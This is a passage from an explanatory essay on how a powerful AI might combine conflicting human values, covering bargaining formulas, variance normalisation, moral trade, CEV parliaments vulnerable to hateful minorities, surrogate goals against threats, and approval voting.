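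Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a decision should include whatever plans the person can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, so she should. This seems reasonable for Jenny, who cannot plan the rest of her life in one sitting. A very capable AI might be able to consider very large plans, which would allow more trading but also settle more of the future in one step.

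Extending the formula from theories to people raises another difficulty. Greaves points out that the formula gives almost no guidance if one theory is indifferent between all outcomes, because that theory's gain is zero under every deal and so every product is zero. A designer could leave indifferent people out, but someone who cares very slightly would then count as fully as someone who cares desperately. The Nash product measures how strongly people prefer one outcome to another on their own scale, but it doesn't reflect whether one person cares less than another about all the outcomes.

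In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of adding up. In the paper they published in 2024, they concluded that bargaining was neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Splitting in proportion

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant start from a simpler intuition about how Jane, a hypothetical donor, should give away her fortune. Under one moral theory, she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and under another, she should support local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money in proportion to her confidence in each theory, and they cite philanthropists who seem to distribute billions of dollars in this way.

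Adding up scores hardly ever leads to a split. Suppose Jane is 60% confident in a theory on which deworming is five times as valuable as soup kitchens, and 40% confident in one on which the reverse is true. Every dollar she moves to deworming raises the total score, weighted by her confidence in each theory, so under this method she should give everything to deworming.

Their alternative treats Jane's mind as a marketplace. Each theory owns a share of her money in proportion to her confidence in it, and can spend that share or make deals with the other theory. Proportional shares are the baseline, and the theories depart from it only when both gain. In another case, Jane is torn between a theory that wants more people to be born and one that wants fewer. Each values a full donation to its own cause at 10 and to the other's at −10, so an even split is worth nothing to either. But both value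 a full donation to malaria nets at 3, so they would agree to buy nets, which is also the Nash solution.

Some choices can't be split. Suppose ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. One theory counts all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Blocking one shaft saves every animal in it but drowns those in the other, while leaving both open saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket for control of the decision. A fair lottery has an expected value of 15 under the first theory and 7.5 under the second. Leaving both shafts open is worth 18 and 9, so both theories agree to it instead of holding the lottery.

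The lottery is harder to accept when there is nothing to trade. If you are 10% confident that you should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, the lottery gives you a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to do whatever is most likely to win the lottery. For competing groups, that would bring back the problem with Bostrom's hidden vote count, because a minority would bargain as if it had a chance that it doesn't have.

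Proportional shares seem more natural for people than for theories. The Preservers can own something and complain if another group takes it, but nobody wrongs a moral theory by giving it no money. The argument from intuition is also weaker than it looks. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that an even split between two linear theories can maximize the Nash product too, but that tossing a coin for the whole sum does equally well. Most donors who like to split their money would probably be less happy with the coin, so something other than expected utility must attract them to splitting. The marketplace accommodates this by assuming proportional shares from the start.

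### Adding up the utilities

The main alternative to bargaining is to put everyone's utilities on a common scale and choose the future with the highest total. One possible scale is the one in the running example, from 0 to 1 for every group. Weighted by population, the totals are 0.735 for M, 0.64 for S, 0.48 for P and 0.30 for E, so M wins here too.

Variance normalisation instead rescales each group's utilities so that all the groups have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean) across the available options. This stops a group from gaining influence just by using bigger numbers. The three groups happen to have nearly equal variances across the four futures, so the method also selects M.

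Its weakness is that the scale depends on which other options are on the list. Ecoffet and Lehman found that a "doomsday" option altered their agent's decisions even though the agent never chose it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a more ordinary example, in which Abdullah has to choose between grant applications and is torn between a theory that counts all animals and one that counts only humans.

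| | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor families | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Fighting an infectious disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If Abdullah gives each theory a probability of 50%, variance normalisation selects the disease programme from the first three applications. Adding the rat experiment changes the selection to cash for poor families, because the experiment's score of −50 shrinks the differences between the other scores in that column to almost nothing.

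Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the variance only across options that allow no Pareto improvement, which would exclude the rats. They add that the Nash solution needs similar protection if its baseline is each theory's worst available result, because a terrible new option can lower that baseline.

### The voter who wants exactly one thing

Thomas Cederborg has a much more serious objection to using variance normalisation for billions of people. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he describes a man called Bob who gives the highest possible utility to exactly one outcome, perhaps one precisely specified AI taking over as soon as possible, and the lowest to all others. Cederborg argues that Bob would outvote everybody else on Earth, even if they all considered his outcome the worst possible.

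Suppose there are *N* options, and Bob gives one of them a utility of 1 and the rest 0. The variance of his utilities is about 1/*N*, so the method multiplies them by about √*N* to raise the variance to 1. For an ordinary voter whose utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the multiplier is only about 3.5. The table shows how many ordinary voters Bob could outweigh if each of them put his preferred option at the bottom of their scale and the alternative at the top.

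| Number of options | Ordinary voters Bob outweighs |
|---|---|
| 4 | Fewer than 1 |
| 8 billion | About 26,000 |
| 10²¹ | About 9 billion |

Seventy yes-or-no details are enough to produce a list of 10²¹ options. Cederborg says this problem doesn't arise when one person weighs up moral theories, because that person considers only a few actions at a time. The first row supports his claim.

He also says that Bob wins however one counts the options, because an ordinary person always has many nearly ideal futures and many nearly terrible ones. This needs some qualification, because if the list includes every possible arrangement of matter, most of the options are equally worthless to everybody. Ordinary people then value only a few options on a very long list, as Bob does, and the method increases their utilities too. If an ordinary person likes *K* of the options and finds the rest worthless,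 Bob outweighs about √*K* such people.

To outvote 8 billion of them, he therefore needs *K* to be above 6.4 × 10¹⁹. That is still easy, because varying 66 yes-or-no details that a person doesn't care about, such as the colours of distant buildings, would produce more than enough versions of one future they like. Restricting the list to options with no possible Pareto improvement probably wouldn't help much either, since with billions of voters almost any change makes someone worse off.

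Counting all those versions as one option would fix this, but somebody would have to rule that the distinctions Bob draws between them don't matter. A short list of options would also limit his influence, as would scaling everyone's preferences from 0 to 1. On that scale Bob gets one vote's worth of influence, although people who see every outcome as either wonderful or terrible still have more influence than those with moderate views. Cederborg's counterexample therefore refutes variance normalisation over any very detailed list of futures, but not adding up preferences in general.

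Bargaining gives Bob much less. His weight in the Nash product is one in 8 billion, and scaling up his utilities doesn't increase it. He can still affect the baseline, and how much he can gain from that depends on how much the others fear his outcome.

### Trading across moral views

Bargaining is useful only if there are deals that both sides prefer to fighting. In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists race to control the first artificial general intelligence, and each side has an even chance of winning. The deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, while the animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if this means removing most habitats. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each.

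They could instead remove 60% of the suffering animals, beginning with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They could keep some of every species and add lifelike robots that don't suffer. Tomasik guesses that this would be worth about 60 to each side. The gain arises because the two sides care most about different parts of nature.

Kaczmarek and colleagues call such deals "moral trade", a term they take from the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote about them in 2015. In an everyday example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about littering, so Bob agrees to start recycling if Annie stops dropping litter.

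Two linear groups that want the same galaxies have less to exchange. Forethought's best hope for them is a "hybrid good", a single use of resources that both groups value. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create beings that are both blissful and wise. If each group controls half the resources, both gain from pooling them to make the hybrid, provided each values it more than half as much as its own ideal. Forethought doubts that many such goods exist for people with very specific ideas of the best use of matter. Similar values can even make trade harder. Two people who worship different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist, because nobody can worship both gods in one act.

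People also pass up deals that seem to benefit both sides. In 2008, Ord suggested that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate could cancel out part of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik offers several guesses about why nobody has organised this. Each side may think its own campaign is more effective, or donors may care more about showing which side they are on. He also cites research on sacred values, which found that people become less willing to compromise when they are offered money to give one up, but are more willing to exchange one sacred value for another. People who hold the Temple Mount sacred might therefore refuse to trade it for any number of galaxies, but might accept some other kind of concession.

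Tomasik thinks it would be easiest to divide the universe before anyone leaves to settle it. The Virgo Supercluster is 110 million light years across, so even a trillion years would allow only about 10,000 rounds of negotiation across it.

### Betting on the facts

Different beliefs can prevent a deal, as when both sides expect to win a fight, but they can also make one possible. Suppose two linear groups each hold half the resources and disagree about whether protons eventually decay, a question that future physicists may be able to answer. Group A puts the chance of decay at 80%, and group B puts it at 20%.

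| | Protons decay | Protons don't decay | What A expects | What B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% each | 50% each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bet | All to A | All to B | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both groups prefer the bet, although neither has anything else to offer. If they were more cautious, they would bet less. With logarithmic utilities, for example, the deal that maximises their combined expected utility gives each group a share equal to the probability it had assigned to the true answer. A would get 80% if protons decay and 20% if they don't.

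The AI researcher Andrew Critch proved a general version of this in 2017. If people with different beliefs build an AI together, an arrangement that they couldn't all agree to improve will usually give more influence over time to those whose beliefs best predict what the AI observes. If they fixed everyone's influence in advance, they would miss some of the expected gains.

These gains are odd because the amount of resources stays the same. Someone who thinks the chance of proton decay is 50% would expect each group to get 0.5 from the bet, the same as from the split, but with a serious risk of getting nothing. The groups agree to the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds. Forethought expects superintelligent advice to make such disagreements less common, and people whose volitions have been extrapolated with the same information should have even fewer. A designer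 who insists that groups keep their different beliefs may therefore be helping one of them lose its future in a bet.

### How many parties should there be?

If trade works well, a rare group with unusually good values could have a large effect. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses this idea to estimate how many people should hold power. If the only goal is to reach a near-best future, its estimate is between 10⁴ and 10⁶ people, assuming they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do.

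The main model has three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with diverse, flourishing beings, which is assumed to be the correct goal. "Rivals" want the same distant resources for something incompatible. "Easygoers" are satisfied with a good life in or near the Milky Way. After an auction, the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies between them, so the value of the future is *B*/(*B* + *R*), where *B* is the number of bodhisattvas and *R* is the number of rivals.

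If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a group of 100 powerholders will probably contain neither, and the expected value is about 1% of the maximum. It rises to 9% with 1,000 powerholders, 43% with 10,000 and almost 50% with 100,000, after which adding people makes hardly any difference. Forethought's guesses for how common bodhisattvas actually are range from one in four to one in a million.

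In a separate model, most people are rivals. Each person prefers their own project but also values a shared project a little. If a unit of resources spent on the shared project is worth a fraction *m* of a unit spent on one's own, *N* people gain by pooling resources when *N* is greater than 1/*m*. Forethought guesses that *m* is between one in a million and one, so the benefit of adding people levels off at about a million. Adding people who disagree might also improve everyone's thinking. Forethought expects most of the benefit of arguing with equals to come from the first ten to a hundred people, and the benefit of having advocates for rare ideas to continue up to about 10,000.

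The reason not to include everyone among the powerholders is that one person might be able to destroy everything. If "destroyers" make up between one in 10⁴ and one in 10⁸ of the population, then adding them to the main model makes it harmful to have more than about 10,000 powerholders. Forethought considers such unilateral destruction rather unlikely.

The final range depends almost entirely on these guesses. For example, the estimate of a million for shared projects comes directly from the assumption that *m* is rarely smaller than a millionth. Forethought acknowledges this, and thinks the best number is probably higher than the models' estimates, partly because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. The models give a good reason to worry about a coup by a handful of similar people, but little reason to exclude anybody from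 a parliament whose members can't act alone, since in the main model extra people do harm only if one of them can destroy everything single-handedly.

### Language models that imagine a negotiation

An AI could also use bargaining for everyday decisions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that the AI aim for the agreement that the affected people would reach in ideal conditions, which they define as the one with the highest Nash product. Working this out takes time and computing power, so the AI should use simpler methods, such as following a rule, when the extra accuracy isn't worth the extra time and computation.

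They tested the idea on four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent has to decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when it can't contact the collaborator to ask. In the 120 hard cases, breaking a rule benefits everyone, including the person it protects. In the 120 easy cases, only the rule-breaker benefits, and not by much.

The researchers told the models to answer directly, apply rules, simulate bargaining between the people affected, or choose between rules and bargaining according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. All the methods did almost perfectly on the easy cases. On the hard ones, applying rules produced many wrong answers, while simulated bargaining was nearly always right but used the most text. Letting the model choose its method gave high accuracy with less text than bargaining, and seemed to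 help the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

These results are encouraging but easy to overrate. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, and for the hard cases they defined the correct answer as the one a simulated bargain would reach, so a model told to simulate one has an advantage. The hard cases are also hard only because a rule blocks something everybody would agree to. They don't test whether a model can choose between M and a deal that is better for the Settlers and worse for everyone else, or whether it would represent the Preservers fairly while also speaking for the Expanders.

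## Hostile minorities and threats

The Settlers compromise with the Expanders partly because they dread the Expanders' favourite future. If a delegation gets its bargaining power from how much others dread what it wants, the most powerful delegates will be the ones representing people who want everyone else to suffer. Thomas Cederborg made this argument against parliamentary CEV in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*.

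### One delegate in a hundred

Cederborg assumes that every delegate represents their person perfectly. A few fanatics believe that everybody else is a heretic and that an AI ought to hurt heretics as much as possible. Suppose the fanatics are 1% of the population. To the other 99%, the future they all favour is worth 1, an empty universe is worth 0, and the fanatics' favourite is worth −100.

The delegates expect a random-dictator lottery if they fail to agree. Its value to the majority is

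0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

This is slightly worse than an empty universe, so the majority would rather give the fanatics every galaxy than take the risk, as long as they promised not to hurt anyone. In general, a minority with a share *p* of the votes can make the outcome worse than an empty universe for the majority if the minority's favourite future is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad for the majority as the majority's own favourite is good. This threshold is 99 for a minority of 1% of the population and 999 for one of 0.1%.

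The concession can also be harmful. Cederborg's fanatics would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. If the maximum is worth −10,000 to the heretics, the lottery is worth about −99 to them, so they would vote for any lesser punishment better than that. In his example of a lesser punishment, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that this heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The heretics will agree even to this if the AI can think of something far worse.

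The running example has the same weakness. If one of the 100 seats goes to a fanatic whose favourite future is worth −100 to each of the other three groups, and the remaining 99 are divided as before, failing to agree is now worth −0.37 to the Settlers, −0.59 to the Expanders and −0.74 to the Preservers. Each of these groups would prefer whichever of the four original futures it likes least, which is worth 0 to it.

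Yudkowsky accepted the argument in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023. He specified that it applies when most people's utilities have "negative skew", meaning that an enemy can do far more harm than a friend can do good with the same resources. He called the argument "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

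### What the fanatics would get

The worst deal the majority would accept is worth −0.01 to them, but they might not have to accept it, because the fanatics also want to avoid the lottery. Suppose the fanatics value punishing everyone at 1, the majority's favourite at 0, and owning the whole universe without hurting anybody at 0.5. The lottery is worth only 0.01 to them, so they would prefer any chance above 2% of owning the universe. This table shows the deal with the highest Nash product, weighted by population.

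| Value of the punishment to the majority | Value of the lottery to the majority | Fanatics' chance of owning everything |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.89 | 2.1% |
| −100 | −0.01 | 3.0% |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | 12% |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | 100% |

With Yudkowsky's numbers, the fanatics could demand the entire future, but this formula would give them only 3% of it. Under Bostrom's hidden count, where the option with the most votes wins, they would get nothing in the first three rows and everything in the last.

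Other fanatics would be harder to appease. If owning the universe were worth only 0.01 to them, they would hold out for all of it. If their utilities were the exact negative of the majority's, any deal better than the lottery for one side would be worse for the other, and the majority would be left with −0.01 under any formula.

The table also supports Cederborg's more general complaint that people gain power by wanting to do more harm. In a milder case from the comments on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, someone who wants everybody else punished accepts a bonus instead, such as extra influence over distant galaxies. The more hateful he is, the larger his bonus. One can object to designing an AI this way without believing in astronomical tortures.

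### Hatred and blackmail

The fanatics' delegates vote for the punishment because the fanatics want it, and they would do so even if nobody could offer them anything. A blackmailer, by contrast, threatens harm only to get something else.

Blackmail in a parliament is harder than it looks, because once talks have failed, a blackmailer's delegate has no reason to waste a vote on a future that the blackmailer doesn't want. A threat to do so is therefore empty unless the delegate can make it binding beforehand. The parliament needs binding promises to reach compromises like M, but its designers could try to allow promises and forbid threats. This would not reduce the fanatics' advantage.

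It may also be hard to tell who is hostile. Cederborg describes two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who both say they oppose all suffering. Todd means it, but Jeff mostly wants other people to have the correct morality, and assumes they would if they knew the facts. When he discovers that well-informed people would still eat meat, he decides they deserve punishment. Nobody could tell the two apart in a debate, and it is usually fair to treat everyone as a Todd, but the parliament would give Jeff far more influence.

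### Removing the lottery

The simplest repair is to let the majority win and tell the delegates that it will. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives a counterexample in which the members of a 51% majority agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Any rule that always picks the option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote will then hurt the 49%, because such votes don't measure how little the majority cares. Adding lotteries to the options doesn't help, since the majority will prefer the "lottery" that always gives it what it wants.

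Real majorities seldom behave like this, partly because it would risk civil war, but an all-powerful AI would remove that risk. The random element makes such behavior risky again, because a 49% chance of losing control of the future is a lot to risk for something that is merely sort of nice. The lottery therefore protects a large minority from a careless majority, but it also gives a small, hateful minority its power.

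Designers might try to get only the first effect by ignoring any option with less than 5% of the votes. This would stop the 1% of fanatics, but it would also take away the bargaining power of small groups that wish nobody harm. Fanatics with just over 5% of the votes would still pass this threshold, and they would need a punishment only about 19 times as bad as the majority's favourite is good.

A majority can harm a minority without being hostile to it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that the majority might ban things it doesn't much value but a minority values highly. The paper compares this to the prohibition of MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist could regard as a ban on the best goods that money can buy.

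### Allowing only Pareto improvements

Another fix keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for futures that leave nobody worse off than some baseline, such as a world without the AI. This would exclude the punishment, but Cederborg objects that it would also exclude everything else, because anything a powerful AI could do, including nothing, would be worse for somebody among billions of people. His fanatics, for instance, consider an AI that leaves heretics unpunished unethical and do not want it to decide the fate of the world. If no compensation would persuade one of them to accept such an AI, and one heretic refuses to be punished, no use of the AI is acceptable to both.

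Such absolute refusals might be rare, but ordinary spite can have the same effect. Someone who dislikes other people's use of a galaxy as much as he values using one himself (*c* = 1 in the earlier formula) needs more than half of the universe before he prefers a division to leaving it all unused, so the rule gives him a larger share for being spiteful. Two such people would need the whole universe between them just to break even, and no division could satisfy three.

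Cederborg calls the proposal incoherent because the delegates would have nothing to vote on. That seems too harsh, since the designers could tell the AI to shut down in that case. But one objector could then prevent everyone else from using the AI for anything. The designers could disregard a few objections, but they would have to choose whose to disregard.

### A say over preferences about yourself

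Under Cederborg's own proposed fix, the AI would count a preference about Steve only if it expressed concern for Steve's wellbeing or if Steve would approve of counting it. The same rule would protect everyone else. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics would not count, so their delegates would gain nothing by voting for punishment, and the heretics would not need to make concessions to avoid it. Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences would not achieve this, because a fanatic may want to punish people out of duty rather than malice.

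Under this rule, which gives people a say over preferences about themselves, the AI would no longer simply do what the group wants. Cederborg gives the example of Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to remain the kind of person who enjoys it. Everybody else wants the AI to change him. They all feel equally strongly, the change has no side effects, and nobody cares about autonomy for its own sake. An AI that follows the group will change Dave, while one that follows the rule will leave him alone. Cederborg thinks any safe design needs this feature, but does not claim it is enough to make a design safe.

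It can be hard to decide what a preference is about. The wish to change Dave is clearly about Dave. The Preservers' wish for empty galaxies could be about the galaxies, or about the Expanders who would otherwise live there. If it is about the Expanders, they can have it struck out, and the Preservers lose the protection the parliament was supposed to give them. A wish to keep a murderer in prison is about the murderer, who probably objects and could have it struck out too. Some fanatics would also say they care about the heretics' wellbeing, because pain saves souls, so somebody must also define wellbeing.

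Cederborg's rule protects the people whose preferences the AI consults. A fanatic could ask the AI to create new minds to punish. Unless the rule protects those minds too, it leaves a gap much like the one that allowed OldSteve's suffering under ELYSIUM.

### Harmless baselines and bounded utilities

Designers could also replace the lottery with a harmless baseline. Giving the fanatics 1% of the resources, instead of a 1% chance of controlling everything, is harmless only if they are also banned from using their share to cause harm. Suppose they fill it with suffering minds, and this is 100 times as bad as an equal amount of flourishing is good. The majority then gets 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 again, this time with certainty. With an effective ban, the majority can count on about 0.99, and the fanatics can't bargain by offering to give up harmful uses. But the ban needs the definition of harm that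 Roko and Cederborg never found.

A commenter on Cederborg's post argued that the problem depends on unbounded utilities. If there is a limit to how bad things can get for a person, the lesser and maximum punishments may be almost equally bad, and nobody would then accept the lesser one for certain to avoid a small chance of the maximum. The commenter compared Cederborg's argument to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss dominates a decision.

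Cederborg accepted that the lesser punishment would not win if the two were nearly equal. He did not expect them to be, because the heretic has to be able to understand the lesser one, while a far cleverer mind designs the maximum one to horrify that particular heretic. He also pointed out that one person in a hundred does not amount to a tiny probability.

A bound has to be tight to be useful. If nothing could be worse than −1, the lottery would be worth 0.98 to the majority, which would then concede at most 2% of the future. With a bound of −10, it would concede up to 11%. Rescaling utilities to run from 0 to 1 makes no difference on its own, because the punishment becomes 0, an empty universe becomes about 0.9901, and the lottery becomes 0.99, so the majority still prefers the empty universe. If people really would refuse a 99% chance of their favourite future because of a 1% chance of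 hell, imposing a tighter bound misrepresents their preferences.

### Guaranteed minimums

One could instead ask what a voting procedure guarantees each person. Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin, in *On guarantees, vetoes, and random dictators*, define a guarantee as the result a person can secure even if everyone else works against them. With three or more voters, the usual rules based on head-to-head votes or on points for rank guarantee nothing, because the others can report the opposite of a voter's ranking and bring about that voter's worst outcome.

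One example has three people and six outcomes. The table shows the chance of each outcome, from a person's worst to their best, when the other two are hostile.

| Procedure | Worst | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Each vetoes one, then choose at random | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Improved random dictator | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

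The improvement in the last row protects someone whom the other two outvote. If those two name the same outcome, the procedure chooses at random among that outcome, the third person's favourite and one other. Under a plain random dictator, the third person would have a two-thirds chance of getting their worst outcome.

Only the veto rules out the worst outcome. In the running example, each group in turn could strike out one of the four futures. If the Settlers strike E, the Expanders strike P and the Preservers strike S, M is left. But if the Settlers go last, after the others have struck E and P, they will strike M and get S.

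Vetoes offer much less protection when there are billions of voters and a very detailed list of futures. If vetoes were split equally among 8 billion people, each person could veto only about one option in 8 billion, and versions of hell could easily make up a larger share of the list. When there are at least as many voters as outcomes, the best possible guarantee is a random draw from the whole list, including the hells. Bogomolnaia and colleagues recommend their approach for small committees and "emphatically not" for political elections. A committee of value-groups might be small enough, but the fanatics would also have a veto if they counted as a group.

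### Would extrapolation remove the hatred?

Defenders of CEV can reply that the delegates represent extrapolated people. Someone who thinks heretics deserve torment may be mistaken about God, or may be acting on a hatred they would disown if they saw it clearly.

Cederborg answers that his fanatics, like Bob in the exchange with Roko, see punishment as a central part of morality and not as a personal grudge. In Jeff's case, better information causes the hostility, because he becomes vindictive only when he learns that other people's disagreement doesn't come from ignorance.

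Extrapolation would probably remove a good deal of hatred, but the lottery would be safe only if it removed nearly all of it. If one person in 100 were a fanatic and extrapolation changed the minds of 99% of them, one person in 10,000 would still be a fanatic. The lottery would then be worse than an empty universe if the fanatics' chosen punishment were 10,000 times as bad as the majority's favourite outcome is good. Nobody knows whether people's utilities extend that far, which is a good reason not to choose a design whose safety depends on the answer.

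### Threats between powerful groups

Groups that control large parts of the future could also threaten one another outside any parliament. Forethought considers one party that cares about animals and another that doesn't. The second could commit to mistreating huge numbers of animals unless the first hands over resources. If the first party complies, it loses resources to purposes it thinks worthless, and if it refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, it would probably prefer that the second party had never existed.

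If people carry out even a few such threats, the harm could cancel the gains from trade. For example, if 1% of all resources goes into executed threats, and those resources do 100 times as much harm as they could have done good, the total value is below zero even if the other 99% does good. Forethought asks how good the future could be, according to different moral views, if a small but meaningful fraction of resources went into executed threats. It doesn't estimate that fraction or the ratio of harm to good.

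| Moral view | Chance of a mostly great future |
|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, and harms don't weigh much more than goods | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit, and harms weigh much more | Unlikely |
| Goods have an upper limit, and harms count on a separate scale | Unlikely |
| Value has no upper limit, and harms don't weigh much more | Uncertain |
| Value has no upper limit, and harms weigh much more | Unlikely |

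In the third row, a galaxy of happiness can't make up for a galaxy of misery once happiness has reached its limit. If harms have an equally large limit, the future will probably reach both and be worth nothing overall.

Threats could do damage even if nobody ever carried one out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who are willing. Forethought isn't sure that a legal system against threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. In its shorter summary, it warns that the future could end up "worse than nothing". Forethought says it hasn't studied the question closely, and there is little public research on it, partly because learning about threats may encourage people to make them. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent the most destructive threats, even if this requires sacrifices.

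### Surrogate goals

If threats can't be prevented, it may be possible to make them less harmful. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests giving an agent an additional goal that wouldn't otherwise matter to anyone. For example, an agent that cares about survival could also care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A blackmailer could then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill. If the agent refuses to give in and the blackmailer carries out the threat, the result is a harmless metal sphere.

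The agent should respond to both threats in the same way, so it may still lose resources. But the blackmailer is no worse off than before, so it has no reason to punish anyone for adopting the new goal. A policy of never giving in makes blackmailers worse off, and they might try to discourage others from adopting it by punishing those who do.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried this with language models in 101 scenarios. In a typical threat, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business unless the user leaves the market. In the surrogate version, the rival threatens to burn the $100 instead. The goal was to make the model give in to both threats equally often.

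Simply explaining the idea in the prompt worked rather poorly. Fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples) worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary one and responds to the translation. Each step has a separate context, because the model might be less likely to give in if its context showed that the threat was harmless. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. The tests covered only how the threatened agent responds, so they don't show that a blackmailer would choose to burn the money.

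That choice depends on whether the blackmailer believes in the new goal. The surrogate threat also has to stay about as effective and as easy to carry out as the original, but a change in mining technology could make platinum spheres much easier to produce. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as a further obstacle, because each side may not know how attractive the different threats are to the other. If many agents adopt surrogate goals, they also have to coordinate. A death threat can frighten a whole family at once, so if each relative has chosen a different meaningless object, the blackmailer may prefer the death threat.

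Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to the instructions people give their representatives that leaves everyone at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have behaved. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that can read one another's code and renegotiate when their first attempt to bargain would end badly.

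According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, under certain assumptions each party can expect at least what it would get from the efficient deal it likes least. When two linear groups divide a universe, the efficient deal each likes least gives it nothing. The guarantee would protect them from a war worse than getting nothing, but it wouldn't secure either of them a share.

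### Bargaining rules that ignore threats

None of this stops a group from gaining by making threats. Suppose two groups with linear utility are dividing the universe, and each gets 0 if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives them half each. Suppose group A can then commit to an attack that would lower its own utility by 0.1 and group B's by 0.4. If the attack becomes the baseline, the Nash solution gives A 65% and B 35%. A rule that ignored the threat would keep the baseline at 0 and the shares equal.

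In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the forum writer Diffractor looks for rules of this kind that fall back on less harmful outcomes when talks fail. Diffractor offers a few promising options but considers the question open. Ignoring a threat doesn't prevent it from being carried out. If A has already bound itself to attack unless it gets 65%, insisting on an equal split will leave A with −0.1 and B with −0.4.

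A rule that ignores threats must also recognise them, and Baumann thinks distinguishing threats from mutually beneficial offers is quite difficult. Suppose the Expanders announce they will build beside the Preservers' border unless the Preservers pay them. This is an ordinary offer if they were going to build there anyway, and extortion if they would build only to get the money. An AI that could extrapolate the Expanders' volition might be able to tell which it is. But by the same test, Cederborg's fanatics are making an ordinary offer, because they would punish the heretics even if nobody could pay them to stop.

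## Approval voting on whole futures

In approval voting, each voter marks every future as acceptable or not, and the future that the most voters find acceptable wins. Nobody makes an offer, so voters don't have to tell offers from threats, as delegates who bargain do.

### The ballot and the count

In *Approval Voting*, Brams and Fishburn (1978) studied the method for elections with a single winner. A voter can vote for as many candidates as they like, but can't rank them or give any candidate more than one vote. Voting for everybody has the same effect as staying at home, because it raises every total by one.

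Approval voting keeps similar candidates from splitting a vote. In 1970 the conservative James Buckley won a US Senate seat in New York with 39%, while Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, who were both more liberal, took 37% and 24%. Brams and Fishburn cite an estimate that Goodell, who came last, would have won under approval voting, with approval from about 59% of voters against about 55% for each of the others. Similarly, Settlers who disagreed about the layout of their towns could approve both versions of S.

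Brams and Fishburn's strongest results concern voters who sort the candidates into good and bad and see no differences within either group. Such a voter has one best ballot whatever anyone else does, which is to approve all the good candidates and no others. When everyone votes this way, no other candidate would beat the winner head to head. Voters who approve both or neither of two candidates are indifferent between them, so the result depends on those who approve only one, and the candidate with more approvals overall wins. Brams and Fishburn proved that no other single-ballot method without rankings has either property for every electorate of this kind.

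The guarantees weaken when voters have more than two levels of preference. With three, whether a voter should approve the middle level depends on how others vote. With four, a voter can sometimes do better by approving a candidate while leaving out one they prefer. Suppose a voter prefers A to B, B to C and C to D, and expects the final race to be either between A and B or between C and D. Approving only A and C helps in both cases, even though the voter prefers B to C. Each group in the running example puts the four futures on four different levels, so these theorems guarantee very little for it.

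### From candidates to futures

Somebody has to write the futures that people vote on, whereas the candidates in an ordinary election already exist. A Settler and an Expander could both approve a "mixed settlement" like M while imagining quite different ones, and no description can be complete. Each option is a course of action that might lead to several futures, so voters need probabilities as well as a description.

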